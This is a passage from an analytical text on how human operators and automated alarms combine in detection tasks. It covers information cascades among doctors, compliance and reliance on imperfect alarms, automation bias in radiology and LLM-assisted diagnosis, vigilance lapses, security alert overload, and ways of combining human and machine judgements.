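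This happens because a doctor's choice does not always depend on the test. Suppose the public belief in an outbreak is 10%. Allowing for the chance that one has just begun raises it to 14.5%, and a positive test, which multiplies the odds by 9, raises the doctor's belief to 60%. That is still below the 71% needed to change the doctor's choice, so the doctor chooses "normal" whatever the test shows, and the agency learns nothing from the choice.

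When the public belief is between 17.6% and 95.5%, the doctor chooses "outbreak" after a positive test but not after a negative one, so the choice reveals the result. Above 95.5%, even a negative test leaves the doctor's belief above 71%, so everyone chooses "outbreak" and the choices are again uninformative. The amount of information in a choice therefore changes only at these two thresholds, which divide the public belief into three ranges. Krishnamurthy proves that with Y possible test results there are at most Y + 1 such ranges.

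Economists call it a *herd* when everyone from some point on makes the same choice, and an *information cascade* when the public belief stops changing because choices no longer reveal anything. Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Dynamics of Social Networks*, notes that if the hidden state never changes, a cascade is certain to start eventually. In the outbreak example, copying when the public belief is low is temporary, because the 5% chance of a new outbreak keeps raising that belief until someone's test result can change their choice again.

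The table follows the best rule from the start.

| Doctor | Public belief before the choice | Does the choice reveal the test? | Public belief afterwards | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | No | 5.0% | Waits |
| 2 | 5.0% | No | 9.8% | Waits |
| 3 | 9.8% | No | 14.3% | Waits |
| 4 | 14.3% | No | 18.5% | Waits |
| 5, chooses "outbreak" | 18.5% | Yes | 72.5% | Announces |
| 5, chooses "normal" | 18.5% | Yes | 3.1% | Waits |
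| 6 | 3.1% | No | 8.0% | Waits |
| 7 | 8.0% | No | 12.6% | Announces |

The agency waits when the public belief is 18.5%, because the next doctor's choice will reveal a test result, which is worth a short delay. It announces at 12.6%, because the next two doctors will still copy, since one more step raises the public belief only to 17.0%. The agency would have to wait for the third doctor's choice to reveal a test result.

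With these numbers, the agency should announce when its belief is in one of four separate ranges: 12.5% to 13.3%, 15.2% to 17.6%, 21.5% to 23.0%, or above 23.6%. In the gaps between these ranges, it should wait, because a useful choice is near enough to be worth waiting for.

Krishnamurthy compares this pattern to *change blindness*, people's failure to notice large changes in a scene. The comparison is a little misleading. He describes the detector as announcing "no change", but a detector that doesn't announce a change simply continues, and the agency that waits at 18.5% has noticed the evidence.

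The gaps also matter less than they appear to in the graphs. Starting from no outbreak, the best rule has an expected cost of 2.70. The best rule with a single threshold has an expected cost of 2.73, only 1% more, even though it amounts to announcing after the third doctor without learning anything from any of them. At a belief of 12.6%, the expected cost of announcing is only about 0.001 lower than that of waiting. Both rules are strange because the penalty for a false alarm is so small. The best rule announces by the seventh doctor at the latest and is wrong about 71% of the time. If the penalty were ten times as large, it would never be best to announce below a belief of about 59%, and these particular gaps would disappear.

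The loss of information is much more serious. An agency that could read the tests would have an expected cost of 1.54, while one that announced at once, without any data, would have a cost of 3. Reading the doctors' choices therefore gives only about a fifth of the benefit of reading their tests.

### Whether anxiety does any work

The doctors' rewards in this example are the four numbers given above, which do not depend on a deposit or on anticipatory feelings. Krishnamurthy's survey shows the same kind of disconnected rule for people who choose the best action at each moment. Several thresholds can therefore arise whenever people see what others have done and pass on only a choice instead of their full belief.

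Anticipation can still change where the jumps occur. Krishnamurthy's second example is detecting match-fixing in cricket from bets. Bettors enjoy the excitement of a bet but become more averse to risk as they grow more suspicious that its underlying value has changed. A monitor sees who bets but not how much. With his numbers, a bettor who gives excitement a weight of 0.5 stops betting once they think the probability of a change is above 0.4%. This threshold rises to 2.5% with a weight of 1 and 9.2% with a weight of 1.3.

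At a weight of 0.5 nobody bets, because the suspicion is always above 0.4%, so the monitor learns nothing. At higher weights some bets carry information, and the graph of the monitor's expected cost has jumps. The best rule still has only one threshold in this example.

Giving bettors better information may do little to help such a monitor. In the same example, with a weight of 1 and a public belief of 20%, making each bettor's private information more accurate did not change the monitor's cost until accuracy passed 92%. At lower accuracy, even a reassuring signal could not bring any bettor's suspicion below 2.5%, so everyone stayed out whatever they had learned.

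Anticipation can interfere more with detection when people commit themselves early. In the holiday example, a woman who gives half weight to the pleasure of waiting always pays the full deposit if the new place might tempt her, and then always goes to the known one. A website could not detect an improvement in the new place from such people's final choices. If they gave no weight to the pleasure of waiting, some would switch to the new place, and they would switch more often as it got better. This is the clearest way anxiety could hide a change in this model, and neither of Krishnamurthy's numerical detection examples includes it.

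### A model with smoother choices

*Quickest Detection for Human-Sensor Systems using Quantum Decision Theory* (Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler, 2022) keeps the same protocol but models human decisions differently. It borrows the mathematics of quantum probability, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device, because some human choices break the ordinary rules of probability. The paper cites an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Volunteers defected 91% of the time when told that the other player had defected, 84% when told that the other had cooperated, and only 66% when told nothing. Under the ordinary rules, the last figure would be a weighted average of the other two, so it would have to lie between 84% and 91%.

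In the model, a person's state of mind evolves until it settles, and the settled state gives a probability for each choice. One parameter sets the balance between quantum and ordinary behaviour, another how well the person tells good payoffs from poor ones, and a third how much forming a belief affects the decision. The detector needs only the probabilities. These change gradually as the person's belief changes, so the information in a choice does too.

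Snow and colleagues conclude that this detector always has a single threshold. Krishnamurthy and Snow (2022) compare the two models in *Quickest Change Detection using Time Inconsistent Anticipatory and Quantum Decision Modeling* and present this as the main difference between them. A single threshold would make such a system easier to build.

The proof has a gap, however. It shows that the choice probabilities are continuous and derives from this that the detector's cost curve is concave (it never bends upwards), which would guarantee a single threshold. But continuity does not imply concavity. Suppose the doctors' sharp switch at 71% became a very steep but smooth curve. The agency's costs would hardly change, and it should still wait at a belief of 14% and announce at 16%. The quantum model may well produce a single threshold at realistic settings, where choices are fairly random, but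 the proof does not establish this for all settings.

Smooth choices are probably closer to those of real operators, whose criteria move from one case to the next. This criterion noise usually makes an operator less useful, but here it could let the agency learn something at beliefs where perfectly steady doctors would all copy. At a public belief of 10%, a steady doctor with a positive test reaches 60% and chooses "normal". Suppose that the doctor's switching point varies and falls below 60% one time in five. One positive test in five would then lead to an "outbreak" choice, while a negative test almost never would. An "outbreak" choice would multiply the odds by about 9, as much as seeing the test itself.

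### Why choices never beat the raw measurements

In both models, a detector that uses people's choices can never have a lower expected loss than one that uses the measurements behind them. Krishnamurthy proves this using Blackwell dominance. One source of information *Blackwell-dominates* another if the second can be produced from the first by relabelling or adding noise. A doctor's choice depends only on the test result and the public belief. The agency already knows the public belief, so it could work out the choices if it had the test results, but it cannot always recover the results from the choices.

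The rest of the proof compares the beliefs each detector ends up with. Suppose the probability of an outbreak is 20% before the test. A positive result, which occurs 26% of the time, raises it to 69%, and a negative one lowers it to 2.7%. If the doctor copies, the agency's belief stays at 20%, which is the average of 69% and 2.7% weighted by how often each result occurs.

Keeping the probability of a change at its average, instead of updating it on a test result, never lowers the expected cost. Suppose the probability is 20%, the agency must decide immediately, and either mistake has a cost of 3. Without the test result, its best choice is not to announce, with an expected cost of 0.60. With the result, it would announce only after a positive, and its expected cost would be 0.30. The same comparison holds for the full problem because the cost curve of a detector that reads the measurements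 is concave. The proof extends the comparison one step at a time to any number of steps.

Snow and colleagues point out that this argument does not depend on quantum probability. It would hold just as well for a perfectly rational person. But their computed examples suggest that the detector does better when the people whose decisions it reads are closer to rational.

The result also limits where the threshold for announcing a change can be. If announcing is best for a detector that will get good measurements if it waits, it must also be best for one that would learn less by waiting. A detector that relies on human decisions should therefore announce at least as readily as one that gets the measurements themselves. The agency in the outbreak example does, since it announces at every belief above 53% and at many lower ones. But Snow and colleagues report the opposite in an example based on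 the prisoner's dilemma, where the threshold was always higher for the detector that relied on human decisions.

The computed threshold for announcing a change is 83.4%, with a false alarm costing 5 and each step of delay costing 1. At 83.3%, the expected cost of announcing is 0.83, the same as the expected cost of one more step of delay. Waiting at that point would make sense only if the next decision settled whether a change had happened, with no further cost. The computed threshold is therefore probably wrong, although the theorem is sound.

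### What the theory leaves out

The dominance result assumes that each person sees one measurement and knows nothing else about the event, so it does not show that people are useless in a detection loop. A doctor who has noticed that half a school is absent has evidence that no test contains, and a detector that used only the test results would miss it. The comparison also requires the raw measurements, but an agency that collects diagnoses often has no access to the data behind them.

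A second assumption is that the detector has an exact model of how people decide. Suppose the doctors have recently seen a colleague blamed for missing an outbreak, and now choose "outbreak" once their private belief reaches 50% instead of 71%. When the public belief is 10%, a doctor with a positive test would now choose "outbreak". The agency still treats this choice as impossible at such a low public belief, so its update divides by zero. A program that allowed for unexpected choices would avoid this failure, but it could still mistake a change in the doctors' fears for a change in the disease.

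Snow and colleagues examine smaller mistakes of this kind. They prove that the extra cost shrinks towards zero as the detector's estimate of the human decision rule gets closer to the truth, and they therefore describe the detector as robust. The guarantee is weak for errors of ordinary size. In their prisoner's dilemma example, if people make some choice 80% of the time and the detector assumes 70%, the formula allows the expected cost to rise by as much as 2.4, while the cost of announcing immediately is at most 5. The actual increase may be much smaller.

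The models also assume that everyone decides in the same way. If people differed, the best rule would vary from person to person, and the detector would need data on who made each decision as well as what they chose.

None of the three papers on these detectors tests one on recorded human decisions. The prisoner's dilemma figures are evidence about how people choose, and Snow and colleagues use settings that can reproduce the pattern. But a model that fits single choices well might still fail on a long series. Krishnamurthy says that people probably do not solve problems like his in their heads. He defends the model by arguing that the people in it follow simple rules that real people also tend to follow, such as being more willing to choose "outbreak" when the test or the public belief points that way. His survey also mentions experiments on herding among human subjects, carried out with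 psychologists, but these concern the copying and not the anxiety.

He lists as an open problem how to tell from a record of someone's actions whether anticipation affects their decisions and, if it does, how to estimate what they value. An agency would have to solve that problem before using the anticipatory detector, because the detector must be given the decision rule in advance.

Two simpler changes to the system would reduce the need for such knowledge. One is to ask each person for a probability instead of a choice. Krishnamurthy notes that the ordinary single threshold applies again when people share their full beliefs, and in his survey he gives the same warning to designers of automated systems that round off probabilities before passing them on. People may report probabilities badly, but the agency could at least tell an 8% from a 60%.

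The other change is to stop people from seeing what their predecessors chose, as screening programmes do when two radiologists read the same mammogram independently. If every doctor in the example started from a fixed belief of 50%, the test result would move that belief to either 90% or 10% and so determine the doctor's choice. Each choice would then reveal a test result, and the agency's expected cost would fall from 2.70 to 1.54. However, the doctors would make worse decisions about their own patients, because they would not be using what their colleagues had already found.

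## How the machine's alarms change the operator's judgement

Doctors who can see earlier doctors' choices sometimes copy them and ignore their own tests. An operator can copy a machine in a similar way, because an alert suggests one answer and the lack of an alert suggests the other. Over time, the operator also learns how often the machine is wrong. Both the machine's suggestions and this experience can move the operator's criterion and change how hard the operator looks at a case.

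### Obeying alarms and trusting silence

*Compliance* means acting on an alarm as if the case were real. *Reliance* means treating a case as harmless when no alarm sounds. The engineer Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). In principle, compliance should depend only on an alarm's predictive value, and reliance only on the share of silent cases that are harmless. For the machine that flagged 5,090 of 100,000 cases, those figures are 1.9% and 99.99%, so a sensible operator would doubt each alarm and be almost certain that an unflagged case is harmless.

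People respond to an alarm's predictive value, the share of its warnings that are real. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, gave volunteers a tracking task, with bonuses and penalties that depended on how accurately they tracked and how quickly they answered warnings. When most warnings were real, the volunteers answered fast. When few were real, they mostly answered late. In between, their response times fell into two clusters, as if they sometimes switched to the warning at once and sometimes finished what they were doing first. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies "essentially optimal" for the payoffs, so a slow answer to an alarm that is usually false is not in itself an error.

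False alarms also seem to make operators trust an alarm less when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

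| Alarm | Alarms that were real | Students' d' | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 56% | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Many misses | 100% | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

Students whose alarm gave many false alarms did worse at the gauge than students with no alarm. They took 1.69 seconds to answer a true alarm, four times as long as students with a perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still agreed with 35% of the false alarms. Misses had a narrower effect. Students whose alarm missed most failures caught 95% of those failures themselves, and they answered in 0.37 seconds when the alarm did sound.

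Tracking error before any alarm shows how much each group relied on silence to mean that the gauge was fine. In the false-alarm group, silence always did mean this, so these students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But their error averaged 243, compared with 98 in the group with a perfect alarm and 131 in the group with no alarm. The miss-prone group averaged 182, which was not significantly different from the false-alarm group's average. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduce only reliance. However, false alarms were so frequent that an alarm came on nine trials in ten, so students may have checked the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, an explanation that Dixon and colleagues also consider.

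Perhaps people just notice false alarms more than misses and come to think of the machine as generally bad. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this by making both errors equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", and were told the correct answer after every image. The researchers measured compliance as how much a red cue lowered the students' criterion, and reliance as how much a green cue raised it.

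The reliability of green cues did not affect compliance, but the reliability of red cues strongly affected reliance. When only 75% of red cues were right, the students ignored the green ones, although 90% of those were right. These students had a d' of about 1.2 without cues, so the best response to such a green cue would have been to raise the criterion by ln(9)/1.2, or about 1.8, but they did not raise it at all. In every condition, the students did worse than they would have by copying the cue.

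Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite result when they had student pilots track a target while an alert warned of approaching aircraft. The alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft in their first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in their second. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they detected conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Different pilots took part in the two experiments, so the comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment. Still, the result can be reconciled with Dixon's, because the second alert sounded for 47% of harmless aircraft, whereas Dixon's sounded on 80% of harmless trials. A few extra false alarms may be worth accepting to reduce misses, up to the point where they interrupt the operator constantly.

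Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often followed alarms without checking as the alarms' predictive value rose, trusted silence more as it became more reliable, and checked the machine's advice more when it did worse. In his own experiment, people adjusted to the two kinds of error separately and moved towards the best strategy as they got feedback on every trial, which is closer to Meyer's original idea than to Dixon's result. The damage to reliance therefore seems real in some tasks but not inevitable. Few operators get feedback on every case, so the laboratory volunteers had a much better chance than most operators of learning how reliable their alarms were.

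### When it is reasonable to ignore an alarm

Whether to check an alarm depends on what the check can achieve. Compared with ignoring the alarm, a check is worthwhile when

p × h × M > k + (1 − p) × f × F

- p is the probability that the alarm is real.
- h and f are the operator's hit rate and false alarm rate when checking.
- M and F are the costs of a miss and a false alarm.
- k is the cost of the check itself.

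The steady operator has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. If checking an alert is a fifth as bad as a false alarm, ignoring alerts is best when fewer than about 0.33% of them are real. If checking is as bad as a false alarm, the limit rises to 1.2%. In the running example, 1.9% of alerts are real, which is above both limits, so ignoring them is a mistake even though 98% are false.

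People who answer every alarm may also be weighing what they gain by looking against what they lose. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, had 60 students operate a simulated mining drill while an alarm signalled when a cart was ready. The false alarm rate ranged from 3% to 15% between groups, but all groups answered about 97% of alarms. Drilling earned 3 points a second and a ready cart earned 100, so a two-second look lost 6 points. Looking was worthwhile if more than about 6% of alarms were real, and most were.

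Predictive value alone can make an alarm look better than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a study of a sepsis alert that hundreds of US hospitals were using. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, 12% of alerts were real, six times the share in the running example. But the alert had a hit rate of only 33% and a false alarm rate of 17%, so an alert only doubled the odds of sepsis. Silence was even less informative. By these figures, it lowered the probability of sepsis from about 6.6% to 5.4%. A nurse who ignored the alert would have lost little, provided she kept watching the patient.

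An operator rarely has such figures and must judge from experience, which can mislead. When 1.9% of alerts are real, a run of 100 false ones happens about 15% of the time by chance. An operator who starts ignoring the alerts after such a run will also stop finding out when they are right. Tracking what happens after people don't respond gives better evidence. In the recordings described earlier, none of the alerts that air traffic controllers left unanswered ended in an operational error. This suggests the controllers had good reasons for not responding, although serious errors are so rare that a few hundred alerts could easily include none.

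Habit can also keep people responding to an alarm they should ignore. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, participants partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, but they kept responding to warnings that carried no information. These warnings were hardest to ignore when they were built into the display the participants were reading.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* means acting on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, against other available evidence. The experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made radiologists take this bias seriously. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

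| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These large gaps do not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because part of each gap comes from the help that radiologists got from right suggestions. Separating the two would require radiologists to read the same cases without any suggestion. The experimenters had also invented the AI, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

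AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports a study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, in which 10 readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. If their sensitivity stayed the same, the lack of an alarm raised their criterion by about 0.8, compared with 0.24 for wishful thinking in the experiment with the larger losses. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these cases, so the readers may also have searched a little less.

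One result from the study suggests that readers did not simply follow the tool. On the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged, their false alarm rate fell from 79% without the tool to 61% with it. The tool displays a suspicion score for each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. Or readers may have been less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which was always the one with AI. In that case, some of the fall from 71% to 39% was unrelated to the absence of marks.

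AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a test with subtler errors. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the experimenters secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the advice first, they followed the altered version 36% of the time. When they judged the image before seeing the advice, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 34% of cases. The second figure is more convincing because a radiologist who sees the advice first may agree with a wrong category by making the same mistake independently, and these radiologists were wrong about 14% of the time without any AI. Judging first evidently gives less protection than one might hope. Marking the areas that had influenced the AI roughly halved both figures, though again the marked images came in a later round.

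Written advice can mislead in the same way. In 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the experimenters had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% and the others 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole effect came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

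A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave partly wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 doctors who had all taken a training course. Those who also saw an estimate of the advice's accuracy scored higher than those who saw only the advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helps, only that this course was not enough.

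In some tasks, experienced operators are less easily swayed by false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share among very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure rests on only 30 readings, but the difference is plausible because an expert who recognises a harmless variant at sight has little reason to defer to the machine.

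Some people are more suspicious of machines than of colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which four radiologists acted as second readers after either an AI or another radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Telling the readers that it came from an AI increased their corrections further. Most of the difference came from false alarms, which this AI made often. The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. By contrast, Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

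How much operators say they trust a machine is an unreliable guide to how much they follow it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The study contrasts this with earlier research in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement. Participants in the pilot judged short written cases, which may be harder to check than a photograph of skin.

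All of these experiments included far more machine errors than a good system would make, and they measured the harm of bad advice, not the net effect of all advice. That net effect can be positive. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, mammogram reading with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary double reading. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. On this evidence, automation bias is a poor reason to avoid AI in breast screening, though it is a reason to look closely at the cases the AI gets wrong.

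### Rare cases and long watches

Even without a machine's advice, people miss a larger share of real cases when those cases are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. This *low-prevalence effect* also occurs among working radiologists. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped known cases into a hospital's ordinary mammography work. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in those cases, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer.

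Much of the evidence on automation bias does not address this problem. Two thirds of the cases in Yan Chen's study were cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) also used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases, to study high prevalence itself. In real screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. Real cases can be rare even among a machine's alerts, as in the running example.

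Researchers disagree about whether the rarity of targets changes the operator's criterion or sensitivity, but false alarm rates can help distinguish the two. Wolfe's volunteers missed 7% of tools when tools were common. Suppose that their false alarm rate was also 7%, which gives a sensitivity (d') of 2.95. When misses rose to 30%, false alarms would have fallen to 0.8% if only the criterion changed, whereas d' would have fallen to 2.0 if false alarms stayed at 7%. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, false alarms did fall when targets were rare, which suggests that the criterion changed. De Voogd's experiment with common and rare gratings supports the same conclusion.

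A stricter criterion is partly the right response to a low base rate. If both errors were equally bad, the best criterion for a volunteer with a d' of 2.95 would rise by 1.56 when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. A rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to a shift of only 0.95. The problem in screening is that operators may adjust more to the base rate than to the harm of a missed cancer.

The criterion does not explain every miss, because people also stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything, and may never look at the part of the image that contains the target. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert therefore proposed in 2010 that the rarity of targets changes two separate limits, one for calling an object a target and one for giving up the search. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that many misses disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. Some had pressed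 "no" out of habit and realised it a moment later. Such slips explain less about the misses of a radiologist, who has time to reconsider, than about those of someone who presses a button every few seconds.

During long watches, operators become more prone to lapses, in which they miss even obvious signals. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report occasional double jumps, a task modelled on radar watching. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. For decades, researchers argued over whether people on long watches become stricter about what they report or see less well. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found evidence for both, as well as for lapses.

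Lapses are easy to mistake for a change in sensitivity or criterion. Suppose the steady operator stops paying attention to 10% of cases and clears them by default. The hit rate drops from 90% to 81% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 9%. The usual formulas would then give a d' of 2.22 instead of 2.56 and a criterion of +0.23 instead of 0. A supervisor might order more training or urge the operator to be less cautious, when the operator needs a break. European limits on how long a screener may review images make more sense if lapses are a large part of the problem.

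### Skill after regular use of AI

An operator who follows a machine for months may get worse at working without it. In his October 2026 review, Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this in medicine, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). The study followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it.

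The drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the doctors did not choose at random which patients to examine without AI, and the patients in that group after the change may have differed from those before it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. Perhaps the doctors could still find adenomas but searched less carefully without AI. A detection rate cannot distinguish between these explanations. Lost skill would require practice, while careless searching might improve as soon as somebody pointed it out.

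Even if the drop is real and lasting, AI could still be worthwhile overall. In two trials reviewed by Sánchez, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If unaided detection falls by 6 points, patients as a group still gain if doctors use AI in more than about 40% of colonoscopies with the smaller benefit, or 30% with the larger one, although patients examined without AI are worse off. This rough calculation assumes that the benefit stays the same after the doctors' own skill has fallen.

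### How these effects combine with hope and haste

The machine's influence sometimes adds to wishful thinking and to the wish to settle a question early, and sometimes works against them.

| Influence on the operator | Compared with wishful thinking | Compared with the wish to settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Many past false alarms | Same direction, more dismissals | Opposite while the operator still checks, same once the operator ignores alarms |
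| No alert on a real case | Same direction | Same direction |
| An alert on a harmless case | Opposite | Same direction, if the operator accepts it unchecked |
| Rare real cases | Same direction | Same direction |
| Lapses on a long watch | Same result without the motive | Same result without the motive |

The second row is the most worrying because an operator who hopes that a scan is normal, wants to move on and sees no mark from the machine has three reasons to stop looking and none to continue. A false alert is safer in this respect, because an operator who hopes the case is harmless has a motive to question it. This could partly explain why Yan Chen's readers lost so much accuracy on unmarked cancers and none on wrongly marked healthy cases, although nobody measured what they hoped for.

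Fear of blame could change this pattern. An operator who expects an inquiry after a miss may find it hard to dismiss a recorded alert, however unreliable the machine, but feel safe passing over a case the machine did not flag. Blame would then add to automation bias both when the machine raises an alert and when it does not. None of the experiments above tested this, because the volunteers faced no blame for their mistakes.

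### Too many alerts in cyber defence

Security analysts can face all of these pressures in one shift. Their software raises an alert when something on a network looks like an attack, and most of these alerts turn out to be harmless. Reliable counts are hard to find because many published ones come from companies that sell products for reducing alerts. An academic study, *99% False Positives* by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), surveyed and interviewed analysts instead. The analysts said that many supposed false alarms were *benign triggers*, in which the software had correctly detected unusual behaviour with a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a rarely used tool. A better detector would still flag these, so analysts need information about the organisation to recognise them.

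Dismissing alerts as routine can have serious consequences. In 2013, criminals stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the US retailer Target. A US Senate committee's staff report concluded that the company appeared to have missed several automated warnings about the attackers' software. Those warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight than they were for the staff who had to pick them out from everything else that arrived that week.

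Overload differs from distrust because an analyst may trust the alerts and still not have time to investigate them. Suppose the 5,090 alerts in the running example arrive over a month, a proper investigation takes half an hour, and five analysts have 800 working hours between them. They can properly investigate 1,600 alerts, or 31%, or they can spend about nine and a half minutes on every alert. If each minute adds independent evidence, d' grows with the square root of the time, so cutting the time per alert would reduce d' from 2.56 to 1.44.

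| Use of the 800 hours | Real intrusions found | Missed or never examined | Harmless alerts reported as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour on 1,600 alerts chosen at random | 27 | 68 | 157 |
| Nine and a half minutes on every alert | 73 | 22 | 1,180 |

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, a quick look at every alert does about half as much harm, even though each judgement is much less accurate. With this queue, closing an alert after a few minutes is the better policy, though an observer might call it premature closure. It is no longer better if every reported intrusion leads to hours of further work for the same team. The calculation also depends on the first few minutes being as informative as the rest. An analyst who needs ten minutes to find the right log would learn almost nothing from a short look.

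A rise in attacks may not make the queue much longer. If the number of real intrusions doubles from 100 to 200 in 100,000 cases, the machine raises 5,180 alerts instead of 5,090, an increase of less than 2%. But the share of alerts that are real almost doubles, from 1.9% to 3.7%. Analysts who judge by workload would not notice the change. If they kept dismissing alerts at the old rate, they would dismiss twice as many intrusions. To detect the change, someone would have to investigate a random sample of the dismissed alerts thoroughly, and an overloaded team will be reluctant to spare the time.

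## Dividing and combining the work of machine and operator

The designers of a detection system can rarely make its operators calmer or give them much more time, but they can decide when an operator sees the machine's answer, what the alarm display shows, how two judgements are combined into one decision, and which cases reach a person. Each choice can correct a particular human fault, though it usually has a drawback.

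### Whether the operator judges first

An operator who sees the machine's answer first may check what it marked and stop searching the rest of the image sooner. If the operator has to record a judgement before seeing the answer, they cannot copy the machine's marks or take the absence of a mark as reassurance. This order guards against automation bias and stopping too soon, but it takes longer because the operator has to search the whole image without help.

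Having operators judge a case before they see the machine's answer is a weak protection if they can change their minds afterwards. In the mammogram test with secretly altered recommendations, radiologists who had judged first still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 34% of cases. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 35 radiologists read chest X-rays unaided and then again with an AI's predictions, while others read with and without the predictions in a random order. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses.

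A stricter arrangement keeps the operator's first answer and combines it with the machine's by a fixed rule. ScreenTrustCAD, a mammography trial, worked this way. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their first readings. If the AI's score passed a set limit, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it, so no single radiologist could dismiss the AI's alert.

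The drawback is that a mark can no longer help during the search, and some misses happen because the radiologist never looks near the tumour. One compromise would be to show the marks after the first answer and let the operator add findings but not withdraw any. That should reduce misses but would also raise the false alarm rate.

### What the alarm display should show

Operators who distrust an alarm often have no good figures on how much trust it deserves. Makers of tests and alarms most often supply hit and correct rejection rates, but to work out how likely a particular alert is to be real, an operator would have to combine these with the base rate, which people do badly.

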